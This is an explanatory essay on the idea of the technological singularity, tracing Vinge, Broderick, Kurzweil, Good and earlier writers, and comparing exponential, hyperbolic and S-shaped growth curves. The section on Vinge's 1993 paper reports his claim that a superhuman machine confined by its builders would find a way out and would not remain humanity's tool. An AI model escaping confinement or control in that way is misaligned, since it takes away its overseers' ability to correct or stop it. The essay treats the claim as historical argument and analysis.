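# The technological singularity, the Spike and Kurzweil's "knee of the curve"

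## What do "singularity", "spike" and "knee of the curve" refer to?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history. Some writers expect it to come from minds more intelligent than any human, others from technological change too fast for people to follow. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did the most to popularize the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) applied it to the moment when technology produces "entities with greater than human intelligence". He argued that our present models of the world stop working after that moment.

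The Australian writer Damien Broderick found "technological Singularity" a mouthful. He chose "the Spike" because the curve of change over time looks like a spike on a graph, as he explains in the opening of his book *The Spike* (first edition 1997; opening reproduced by the bookseller ValoreBooks). In a mailing-list post, *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) called "Spike" a memorable synonym for Vinge's term. But he then gave as the key idea that exponential change puts up "a wall or horizon" past which nobody can see, whereas Vinge had presented this as a consequence.

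Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, also predicts a singularity, and he calls an earlier stage the "knee of the curve". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. In his account, the trend turns explosive soon afterwards, and before the middle of this century the growth of technology will be so steep that it looks vertical.

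Vinge's "singularity" refers to an event with a definite cause, Broderick's "spike" comes from the look of a line on a chart, and Kurzweil's "knee" is a place on such a line where nothing dramatic need have happened yet. Readers often treat the three terms as interchangeable, and Broderick's remark encourages them to. Whether these writers are describing one phenomenon or several depends largely on what kind of curve each has in mind and what he takes "singularity" to mean.

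### Four kinds of growth

A quantity's doubling time is the time it takes to reach twice its present size. The easiest way to tell kinds of growth apart is to see how the doubling time changes as the quantity grows.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays the same. As Broderick explained in *The Spike*, going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and ten doublings multiply the starting value by about a thousand.

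Two other kinds of growth are faster than exponential. In double exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes this as exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth. Doubling times shrink towards zero, but the quantity is still finite on every future date. Hyperbolic growth follows a formula such as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is a fixed future date. Its doubling times also shrink, but fast enough that infinitely many doublings occur before *T*.

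Suppose that some quantity, say the speed of a computer in arbitrary units, starts at 2 and reaches 4 after two years. All four kinds of growth can pass through those two points, and over those two years they are hard to tell apart. Their later courses have little in common:

| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Size at year 3 | Size at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 5 | 12 |
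| Exponential | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 5.7 | 64 |
| Double exponential | 2 years | 1.17 years | 0.83 years | 0.64 years | 7.1 | about 4.3 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 8 | none: infinite at year 4 |

Doubling times shrink toward zero in both of the last two rows, but only in the hyperbolic case does the value become infinite at a finite date. In the double exponential case, three doublings take 4 years, seven take 6 years and thirty-one take 10 years. The total time keeps rising, slowly but without limit, so the value is finite at every date. In the hyperbolic case, the first doubling takes 2 years, and the total then rises to 3, 3½ and 3¾ years but never passes 4, so the value grows without limit as year 4 approaches.

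Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes that hyperbolic sequence from a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last. Mathematicians call the date at which such a curve reaches infinity a vertical asymptote, or a finite-time singularity. The hyperbola is the simplest curve that has one, though Ord shows that there are others. He also warns that if doubling times shrink towards zero, growth is faster than exponential, but the curve does not necessarily have an asymptote.

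For a hyperbola, the doubling time is always half the time left before the asymptote. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, calculated this for a curve on the scale of human history that goes to infinity in about 2078. Its doubling time is 540 years in the year 1000, 490 years in 1100, and 40 years in 2000. Nielsen thinks that nobody should describe such a curve by its doubling time, since the figure is immediately out of date. His rule is stricter than it needs to be, because the changing doubling times are what distinguish the rows of the table. But his warning is fair, because projecting a single doubling time forward assumes that the growth is exponential.

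Futurists often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast". Vinge wrote in 1993 of "an exponential runaway", a few sentences after predicting that intelligent machines would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. If the time scales keep shortening and the gains do not dwindle, growth is faster than exponential. A reader has to check what an author says about the doubling time to find out which curve the author means.

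### S-curves, and two ways of drawing the same line

Real processes seldom grow exponentially for long. Bacteria in a dish run out of food, and a market runs out of customers. Growth that starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, follows an S-curve. Suppose the exponential quantity in the table had a ceiling of 1,000 and followed the logistic function, the standard formula for S-curves. The ceiling would make little difference at year 10, when the quantity would be about 60 instead of 64. At year 18 it would be 506 instead of 1,024, and it could never double again because it would be past half its ceiling. At year 30 it would be 985, while the exponential would have passed 65,000.

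Someone who measured the quantity during the first ten years, with the usual measurement errors, could not tell whether it had a ceiling, let alone where. Ord says that an exponential is often a good model of how a process starts, but over a longer period it turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. He expects hyperbolic growth to stop in the same way, probably sooner.

Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, reports a 1995 talk in which Vinge started from the point that exponential growth within any specific process is bound to saturate. Kurzweil accepts this for any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. But he claims that when one method has exhausted its potential, another takes over, so that a chain of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to an exponential for technology as a whole. We cannot tell from the curves so far whether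 the next method will turn up.

How a curve looks depends a good deal on the scale of its vertical axis. On an ordinary plot, equal steps up the axis stand for equal amounts. If the exponential from the table is plotted this way from year 0 to year 20, it ends at 2,048, and the 64 of year 10 sits at about 3 per cent of the graph's height. The line looks almost flat for the first half and then seems to shoot up. On a logarithmic plot, equal steps stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 2 to 4 is the same as the distance from 1,024 to 2,048. The same numbers then form a straight line, which is one way to see why the blogger amitp (2005), in *singularity is near*, objected that exponential curves have no knees.

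Kurzweil knows the effect well and uses it himself in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, where his example is the early internet. It grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 in three yearly doublings. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, again in three years. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic plot. But the first interested a few thousand scientists, while the second changed daily life, and he wants readers to notice this change in consequences.

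A logarithmic plot can also be used to test whether growth is exponential, since exponential growth appears as a straight line. Linear growth and S-curves bend towards the horizontal, while double exponential and hyperbolic growth bend upwards. In 2001 Kurzweil applied this test to the speed for a given price of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and the line bent upwards. By his figures, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the growth was double exponential. If his figures are right, the shrinking doubling times rule out a plain exponential, but they would also fit the early part of a hyperbola.

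To identify a hyperbola, Nielsen recommends a third kind of plot, which shows one divided by the quantity. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line that slopes downwards and reaches zero on the date of the asymptote. In the example, the values are ½ at the start, ¼ at year 2, ⅛ at year 3 and zero at year 4. An exponential falls towards zero but never reaches it.

### What the word "singularity" borrows from mathematics and physics

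In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, most familiarly by going to infinity. Kurzweil's example is a constant divided by a number that gets closer and closer to zero. The hyperbola in the table, 8/(4 − *t*), is of this kind. It equals 8 at year 3 and 800 a few days before year 4. At year 4 it is undefined, because the denominator is zero.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) and many popular accounts, the technological singularity is named after the point where a mathematical function goes to infinity, with the rate of progress as the function. Vinge explained his choice of the word differently. In his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a mathematical singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing there need become infinite. A function can also lose its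 regularity by jumping from one value to another or by turning a sharp corner. An author can therefore seriously intend the mathematical analogy when writing about a singularity in history without predicting that anything will become infinite.

The second source is physics, where the standard example is the centre of a black hole, where matter has collapsed under its own weight. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density there. Few physicists believe the density is really infinite. They generally take the result as a sign that the theory fails at that point and another is needed, and Ord suggests reading the asymptotes in models of technological growth the same way. Carrigan (2018), in *Accelerating into the singularity*, quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who defines a singularity in physics as a place where mathematics breaks down "and our capacity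 for comprehension along with it". Shanahan defines a singularity in history as a change so drastic that the economy, the government and the law do not survive in their present form.

Writers on the subject regularly confuse the centre of a black hole with its event horizon, which lies some way out from the centre. The horizon is the boundary inside which gravity is too strong for light to escape. No signal from inside can reach an observer outside, so the horizon limits what outsiders can know. But nothing is infinite at the horizon, and the laws of physics still hold there, whereas the theory breaks down at the singularity in the centre. A traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon.

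Vinge's use of "singularity" draws on both images. His 2005 notes describe the physical sense as a place where the rules profoundly change, which fits the centre of the black hole, and where what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable", which fits the horizon. In an interview archived by Elon University, he explained the name more bluntly, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

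Broderick describes a third kind of horizon. He wrote in 1998 that the Spike, like all horizons, will recede as we approach it. That is true of a sailor's horizon but not of a black hole's, which stays in place while the traveller falls through it. On this view, people may never reach the wall, because the stretch of future they can foresee moves with them. He also thought there was more to the Spike than opacity. When a 2004 blog post, *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, invited alternatives, he replied in the comments that "the Curtain" or "the Wall" would fail to convey the acceleration.

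Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a period of extremely steep growth, too fast for unaided humans to keep up with, and dropped most of the word's meaning from mathematics and physics. In 2001 he explained that a singularity in mathematics implies infinity, but said the growth he expected would remain finite, with no break in the curve, however sudden it looked to people at the time. He also disagreed with those who compare the singularity to an event horizon that nobody can see past, because he thought human powers of abstraction were good enough to make meaningful statements about life after it.

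## Where did the idea of a technological singularity come from?

The idea comes from two separate arguments. In the 1950s and early 1960s, several writers concluded from the accelerating progress of technology that it was heading for some kind of break. Their argument did not depend on intelligent machines. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued, without relying on a historical trend, that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Vinge combined the two arguments in the 1980s, proposing that greater-than-human intelligence would cause the break.

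### Accelerating change: von Neumann, Heinlein and Stine

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in connection with technological progress in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and did much to shape the first electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

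People usually quote this as a saying of von Neumann's, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam's text does not establish that the word was von Neumann's. In the sentence before, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on how the interests of humanity may change. He then reports, without quotation marks, only that "one conversation centered on" the subject of acceleration. He does not date the conversation or say which of the two men chose the word. An archived file of letters and drafts, Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), in *Ulam Obituary*, shows that the sentence was already in his first draft, again without quotation marks. He sent that draft to Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, apologizing that he had written it in haste.

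"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/*x* goes to infinity at zero, but near an essential singularity a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, however small the region around the point. On this strict reading, the phrase describes a future that nobody can project, and nothing in it need grow without limit. On the next page, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history guided his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Singularities obstruct such an extension. Ulam did not connect the two passages, though, and "essential singularity" may have been just a mathematician's figure of speech.

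The remark concerns technology in general and contains nothing about machines that outthink people, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on the theory of automata. Vinge commented that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", while Kurzweil takes the remark as an early recognition that progress is exponential.

Robert Heinlein, then the best-known American writer of science fiction, made a similar case in an essay for a popular audience. According to the Heinlein Archive, he wrote it in 1949 and 1950 for *Cosmopolitan*, which turned it down. *Galaxy Science Fiction* published it in February 1952 as "Where To?". Heinlein drew a curve of human achievement and extended it into the future with four dotted lines. On the first line, progress stops more or less at once, and on the second it slows as returns diminish. On the third it continues at the present rate, and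 on the fourth it keeps accelerating. He argued that the facts supported only the fourth.

The graph has no numbers on it, as the magazine Black Gate points out in *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*. An exponential, a double exponential and a hyperbola could all match Heinlein's fourth line. A more serious objection, from the blog Observational Epidemiology (2018), is that he started the curve in 1900, at the end of an enormous burst of invention. Starting it a few decades earlier would have spoiled the shape. The blog also questions whether progress accelerated steadily from decade to decade between 1900 and 1940. On this account, several technologies happened to be on the steep part of their S-curves after the war, and people at the time naturally felt that they were on one exponential slope.

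Heinlein's specific predictions for 2000 were mixed. He foresaw a telephone small enough for a handbag, but also a cure for cancer and travel around the solar system for everyone. He listed "manlike robots with manlike reactions" and a real understanding of what thought is among the things people would not get soon, if ever. So he expected progress to keep accelerating to the end of the century without thinking machines to drive it.

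G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, went further than Heinlein and put dates on his curves. His article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in May 1961, and an anthology reprinted a long excerpt as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. His main example was the top speed at which people can travel. The table below uses his figures, with the speed of a spacecraft in orbit filled in, and adds the average doubling time between one row and the next:

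| Date | Fastest means of travel | Speed | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | Running | 10 mph | |
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 mph | about 18,000 years |
| 1800 | Ship | 40 mph | about 9,000 years |
| 1905 | Train | 128 mph | about 63 years |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 mph | about 17 years |
| 1961 | Spacecraft in orbit | about 17,500 mph | about 4½ years |

Stine saw that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, and that a vehicle based on a new idea then took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Kurzweil later relied on the same chain of S-curves. Stine also tested the curve's shape much as Kurzweil would. He plotted the speeds on logarithmic paper, and the line still bent upwards. He then used a reversed logarithmic scale for time as well, which should straighten a hyperbola if one counts back from the right date, but the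 line still bent upwards. He concluded that the curve became vertical by 1982, and that people would by then reach "near-infinite speeds".

He had some reason to trust the method. By his account, officers at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research used the same curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. He was also right that a person would reach orbit in 1961. Encouraged, he claimed that every trend curve became vertical before 2000. He predicted that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun puts out. He also predicted that the Earth would have no room left for its population early in the twenty-first century. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published a hyperbola for population growth the year before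 he made these predictions.

Astronauts on the Apollo flights reached almost 25,000 mph, and nobody had gone faster by 1982. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, an extract from his book that he posted to a mailing list, called the curves "totally bogus" because they treated four or five separate histories as one process. He pointed out that runners keep breaking records, yet nobody concludes that one of them will eventually run a mile in a tenth of a second. Stine had admitted that he had "no idea" how anyone would reach such speeds, but he reasoned that a breakthrough must be coming because the curve required one. A curve fitted to past inventions cannot cause the next invention, and relativity forbids the breakthrough Stine expected. Gregory Sullivan, who brought up the article on the same list in *PREDICTION* (1996), thought that it contained many of the key ideas behind the singularity and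 also showed how badly simple extrapolation can go wrong.

Computers are fifth on Stine's list of six trends. He expected that by 1970 a computer might have as many circuits as the brain, which he put at four billion, and he asked whether such machines would think. But he told his readers to assume that mankind would not let its machines replace it. It did not occur to him that thinking machines might drive the other trends upward.

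### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, supplied a mechanism. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Good 1964*, reproduces his note on the history of the paper, which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963 and reached its final form in May 1964. It came out the following year in the series *Advances in Computers*. Most of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* deals with memory, meaning and how groups of brain cells might represent them. The famous argument takes up a few sentences, and it goes like this:

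1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

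The step to 3 is nearly sound. Premises 1 and 2 imply a machine that designs machines better than any person does. If that machine is the best that people could build, it can build something better than itself. However, computers are designed by an industry of thousands, and the machine might outdo any individual without outdoing the industry. This would probably only delay the result, because one could run many copies of the machine.

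Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may not add up to much. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 on some scale, the next adds ½, the one after that ¼, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 2. An explosion requires that the gains not dwindle like this, and that the rounds not lengthen so much that the process crawls. The kind of curve also depends on the generation time, the time one round takes. If every machine is twice as able as its designer and each round takes a year, growth is exponential. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, growth follows the hyperbola from the table of growth curves. Good's premises are compatible with all three outcomes, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

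His definition, however, is stricter than necessary for the argument. A machine that was hopeless at poetry and conversation could still start the loop if it was good enough at designing machines.

Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but they did not. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one. Near the end, Good discussed the later machines that ultraintelligent machines would design. "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he asked, in a passage quoted in Virginia Tech's record of the paper. Vinge later made this uncertainty a central part of his theory.

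### How Vinge joined the two ideas

Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces that interview and part of his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In the column, Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that this already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

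In the interview, Vinge also explained how he differed from von Neumann. Both thought progress would lead to a situation people could not know in advance, but Vinge thought this would happen because technology "creates something that is smarter than human". After that, he said, "the creative impetus would not be from us".

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) deals with the problem he described in the column, that a writer cannot imagine what happens after the singularity. His characters miss the event, so the story never has to show it. They spend the critical period inside fields that stop time and come out into a far future without other people. *Singularity*, in the SF Encyclopedia, notes that Vinge only implies that the rest of humanity went through the singularity and vanished.

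### The 1993 paper

Vinge set out the argument in full at the NASA symposium in March 1993, and a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter. He began with four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. People might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that one could reasonably call them superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

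Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But the first three all depend on better computer hardware, as he acknowledged, so a stall in hardware would hurt all three and leave only the biological route.

Progress in hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and Vinge used that curve only to estimate when the event would come. In his theory, faster computers matter because they may make a new kind of mind possible, and that mind would change history. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote. Without it, he expected technical riches that people would never properly absorb, roughly the future Heinlein had described.

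Vinge argued that progress would be much faster once such minds were driving it, and that it would include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". This is Good's loop with less time between generations. Vinge saw "no reason why" this should not happen, but he did not show that it must. For one thing, he did not consider whether each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

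Instead of a proof, Vinge offered a comparison with evolution. Animals can solve problems and adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. In natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator": variations appear in real animals, most of the failures die, and the result takes generations. Humans can model the world in their heads and imagine what an action would do, so they can reject a bad idea after a moment's thought. This lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

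The comparison shows that a new way of finding solutions has sped up change at least once, but it gives weaker support to the claim about ever-shorter time scales. Humans have been able to imagine the results of different actions for tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time technology changed slowly. Faster change depended on language and writing, which let people build on what others had worked out, as well as on fast individual brains.

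Our old models would fail at that point for two reasons. The first is that people have based their models of history, economics and politics on a world in which humans are the cleverest agents. The second is that we could not predict what a mind better in kind than ours would do, however long we thought about it. Vinge called such a mind "strongly superhuman", and distinguished it from a "weakly superhuman" one, which would be like a human mind running very fast. A weakly superhuman mind running a million times faster than ours would live through a year in about 32 seconds of our time, but given enough time we could perhaps still follow its reasoning afterwards. To illustrate the stronger kind, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. We would be in the dog's position with a strongly superhuman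 mind. Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge on this point.

The same distinction explains why Vinge did not share Good's hope for a docile machine. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had suggested locking up superhuman devices and examining their results. Vinge replied that even a weakly superhuman device, thinking a million times faster than the people confining it, would find a way out. He also did not expect governments to prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else reached it first.

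Much of the rest of the paper is about the less dramatic routes, which he called "intelligence amplification". He suspected they were much easier than AI, because they build on the human mind, where evolution has already solved the hardest problems. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and direct links to the brain, which would help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. He also thought people greatly underestimated the internet. Popular accounts tend to leave this part out and treat the singularity as purely a matter of AI.

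Vinge also considered what we should expect to see if he was wrong. He mentioned the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had both argued that machines cannot have human-like minds. But he gave more space to a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992. Most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority believed that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, in which case the hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

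If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of 1,000 in 15 years and ten billion in 50. Vinge did not think the trend would simply continue for 50 years. He said we might never see a singularity if the pessimistic estimate was correct, or if Searle or Penrose was right. In that case, machines would not become clever enough to take over the design of better hardware, and the work would become too hard for people, so the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Digital signal processing might become awesome, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would also be an end of progress.

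He also named signs that would point the other way: automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true, and even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. These signs are much easier to find than to rule out, because ordinary technical progress could also produce each of them. The flattening hardware curve is the better test because it comes with an approximate date.

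### Vinge's dates

The best-known prediction is in the abstract of the NASA paper, quoted on the website History of Information in *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The human era would end shortly after that, according to the abstract. In the body of the paper, Vinge wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would actually be created during those thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the past thirty years. To make clear which thirty years he meant, Vinge added: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

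The thirty years ended in March 2023, and as of December 2026 the human era has not ended. The thirty-year forecast in the body of the paper has failed, unless one counts the AI systems of early 2023 as more intelligent than people. The version in the abstract is harder to judge because it concerns only the means, which we might have for years before anyone put them together in the right way. Vinge's range is the fairest thing to hold him to, because he gave it for that purpose, and its outer limit of 2030 is still four years away. He died in March 2024.

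Some critics dismissed the singularity too soon. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling complained in a 2004 talk that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible, according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2004), which promotes long-term thinking. But 2005 was only the earliest date that would not have surprised Vinge, so its passing without a singularity would be weak evidence against him. Sterling also said that computer networks had sped up wildly while water networks had not. That would have been a fair reply to Stine, who thought that every curve was going vertical. It is a weaker objection to Vinge, whose argument depends only on the technologies that lead to a new mind.

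### If no singularity comes

Three years later, Vinge himself spoke to the same foundation, in a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). He again defined the singularity as the creation of beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and said that what came after would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring catastrophes, but he held that a good science-fiction writer should always consider the alternatives.

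He thought one plausible reason the singularity might not happen was that people might never work out how to write programs that make powerful machines intelligent. In the resulting period, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly until people have to abandon them. Customers who can't make use of faster chips stop buying them. Manufacturers then slow down, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, breaks down even though no physical limit has been reached. Basic research in materials then begins to stagnate too, partly for lack of new computers. He joked that by 2040, old nerds in retirement homes would be wandering about and asking where the Singularity was.

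In 1993 he had expected hardware to level off because the design work would be too hard for people, but now his reason was that nobody would want to buy the product. In both versions, hardware levels off because the intelligence is missing. Such charts are usually read the other way, with the rise in hardware coming first and intelligence following. *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) described the singularity as the case in which exponential growth in hardware continues "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". His theory does not depend on what the curve does after that.

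Vinge sketched three longer-run futures without a singularity. In the first, nuclear powers return to the stand-off of the Cold War, and a nuclear war destroys civilization in an afternoon. In the second, a long golden age, the population declines peacefully and everybody comes to have a high standard of living. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, disasters repeatedly set civilization back, and it recovers each time. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth as humanity's best hope in that case, and urged people to reject any big programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to make reaching orbit at least ten times cheaper.

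## What is Broderick's Spike, and how does it differ from Vinge's singularity?

Damien Broderick's *The Spike* grew out of a 1996 mailing-list debate among futurists about whether some abrupt change might replace present civilization within the next fifty years. Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert who took part, described the two camps in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (1997). Some expected a "spike", a sudden break that would probably start with a small group of people. Others expected a "swell", which would take longer and involve more people from the beginning. According to Clemmensen, Broderick made this discussion the core of the book and quoted many of the participants at length.

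Broderick did not want the name limited to one view of how quickly the rupture would happen. When Clemmensen used "spike" in 1998 for the instantaneous scenario only, Broderick objected that he did not expect the rupture to happen overnight or even within a year. He wrote that, from where we stand, we cannot see whether the wall ahead is swelling or "jutting straight up out of the ground".

*The Spike* came out in Australia in 1997 and in a revised US edition in 2001. Broderick called it the first book-length treatment of the singularity. The SF Encyclopedia names two such works of non-fiction, *The Spike* and Ray Hammond's *The World in 2030*, which appeared ten years later. Publishers Weekly thought the revised edition might bring the debate to a wider public, although its vocabulary might still be too technical for the average reader. Its reviewer took the title to mean that scientific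 change had "spiked" over the past 500 years. By contrast, Artbyte Magazine, which Macmillan quotes on its page for the book, put the Spike "where history as we know it comes to an end".

### One name for three things

Both readings have some support in the text, because Broderick uses the word "Spike" in three ways. In the opening chapter, *The Headlong Rush of Time*, it is the part of a curve where history's slowly rising line of progress "quickly roars straight up some time after 2030 and before 2100". Earlier in the same chapter, it is a limit to foresight, "a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies". Elsewhere in the book, it means the arrival of a machine intelligence that improves itself. Broderick imagines people and the internet merging into a hybrid mind, which then corrects its own defects and adds memory and better programs, "all of this within weeks of ignition".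 He asks whether the Spike had promised this from the start.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the same three ideas in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection to which Broderick also contributed. Bostrom called them verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability, and pointed out that they need not occur together. For example, machines might surpass us and progress might become extremely steep, but people could still foresee much of what follows. Bostrom considered whether to call this a singularity a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not misunderstand one another.

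Vinge and Broderick would probably settle it differently. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes a message in which Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He wrote that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, further progress will be harder to understand than any past advance. He left open whether the change would come abruptly (a "hard takeoff") or gradually (a "soft takeoff"). He did think it plausible that progress would look vertical compared with the human period, because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. But in his account, the new minds cause this steepness.

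Vinge had called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, so he could hardly deny that one had happened in Bostrom's example. But the example has no horizon, which Broderick had called the key postulate. Conversely, if ordinary human technology changed so fast that nobody could see ahead, that would be a Spike but not a singularity in Vinge's sense.

In the same discussion, Vinge gave two reasons for not adopting the word "horizon". First, people have crossed technological horizons before and their flexible minds have coped, but he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that whoever crosses it remains the same person. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child, and few people would describe a child as an embryo with wider horizons. He conceded that people who became superhuman might see the change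 as a horizon.

Bostrom had a more practical objection to making unpredictability part of the definition. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way. This is awkward for Broderick, who in the same collection called for "hard thinking and public dialogue" so that we could keep control. He also cannot have meant "wall" quite literally, because he described some of what lies beyond it. Devices that assemble goods to order would make theft pointless, and people would rewrite their own DNA.

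### The curve in the book

The curve in Broderick's opening chapter is an ordinary exponential, with a fixed doubling time. He follows it through ten doublings, to about 1,000 times its starting value, and then writes that "a short time later" it rises by a million in a single step. But the climb from 1,000 to a million takes another ten doublings, as long as the climb from 1 to 1,000. The line seems to go straight up only because of how he plots it.

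The wording makes better sense if the curve is exponential only until machines overtake human intelligence. Each generation of machines might then shorten the wait for the next, and the line could really become vertical. Broderick found something close to this change of shape in Vinge and Clemmensen, although the opening chapter does not describe it.

Broderick reports that Vinge, in his 1995 talk to the San Diego chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery, warned that growth in a single process may even collapse, as an animal population does when it outgrows its food supply. But like Stine, Vinge expected new technologies to keep taking over from old ones, so that the combined curve is usually "a superposition of saturating curves of the individual technologies". He used the same picture again in 2005. In 1995 he expected the trends in computing to last another three decades.

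One of his examples was the internet, which was growing by 30 per cent a month. He was wrong to think that even this could continue for a long time, because 30 per cent a month is a factor of 23 a year. Starting from a million machines, the internet would have had one for every person on Earth within three years.

Vinge again compared optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain, but he was less worried by Roger Penrose's idea that neurons exploit some undiscovered physics. In 1993 he had allowed that there might be no singularity if Penrose was right. Now he replied that engineers could learn to exploit that physics too, perhaps after some extra decades.

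He cared most about what came next, asking "What do you build five months after that!" Broderick explains that a human-level machine in charge of its own development, doubling its speed and storage "every eighteen months or much faster", soon becomes superhuman. Much depends on "or much faster", because at one doubling every 18 months the machine would be only 21 per cent better after five months. That would be a good engineering result, but not a break in history.

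### Broderick's doubts, and a test with prime numbers

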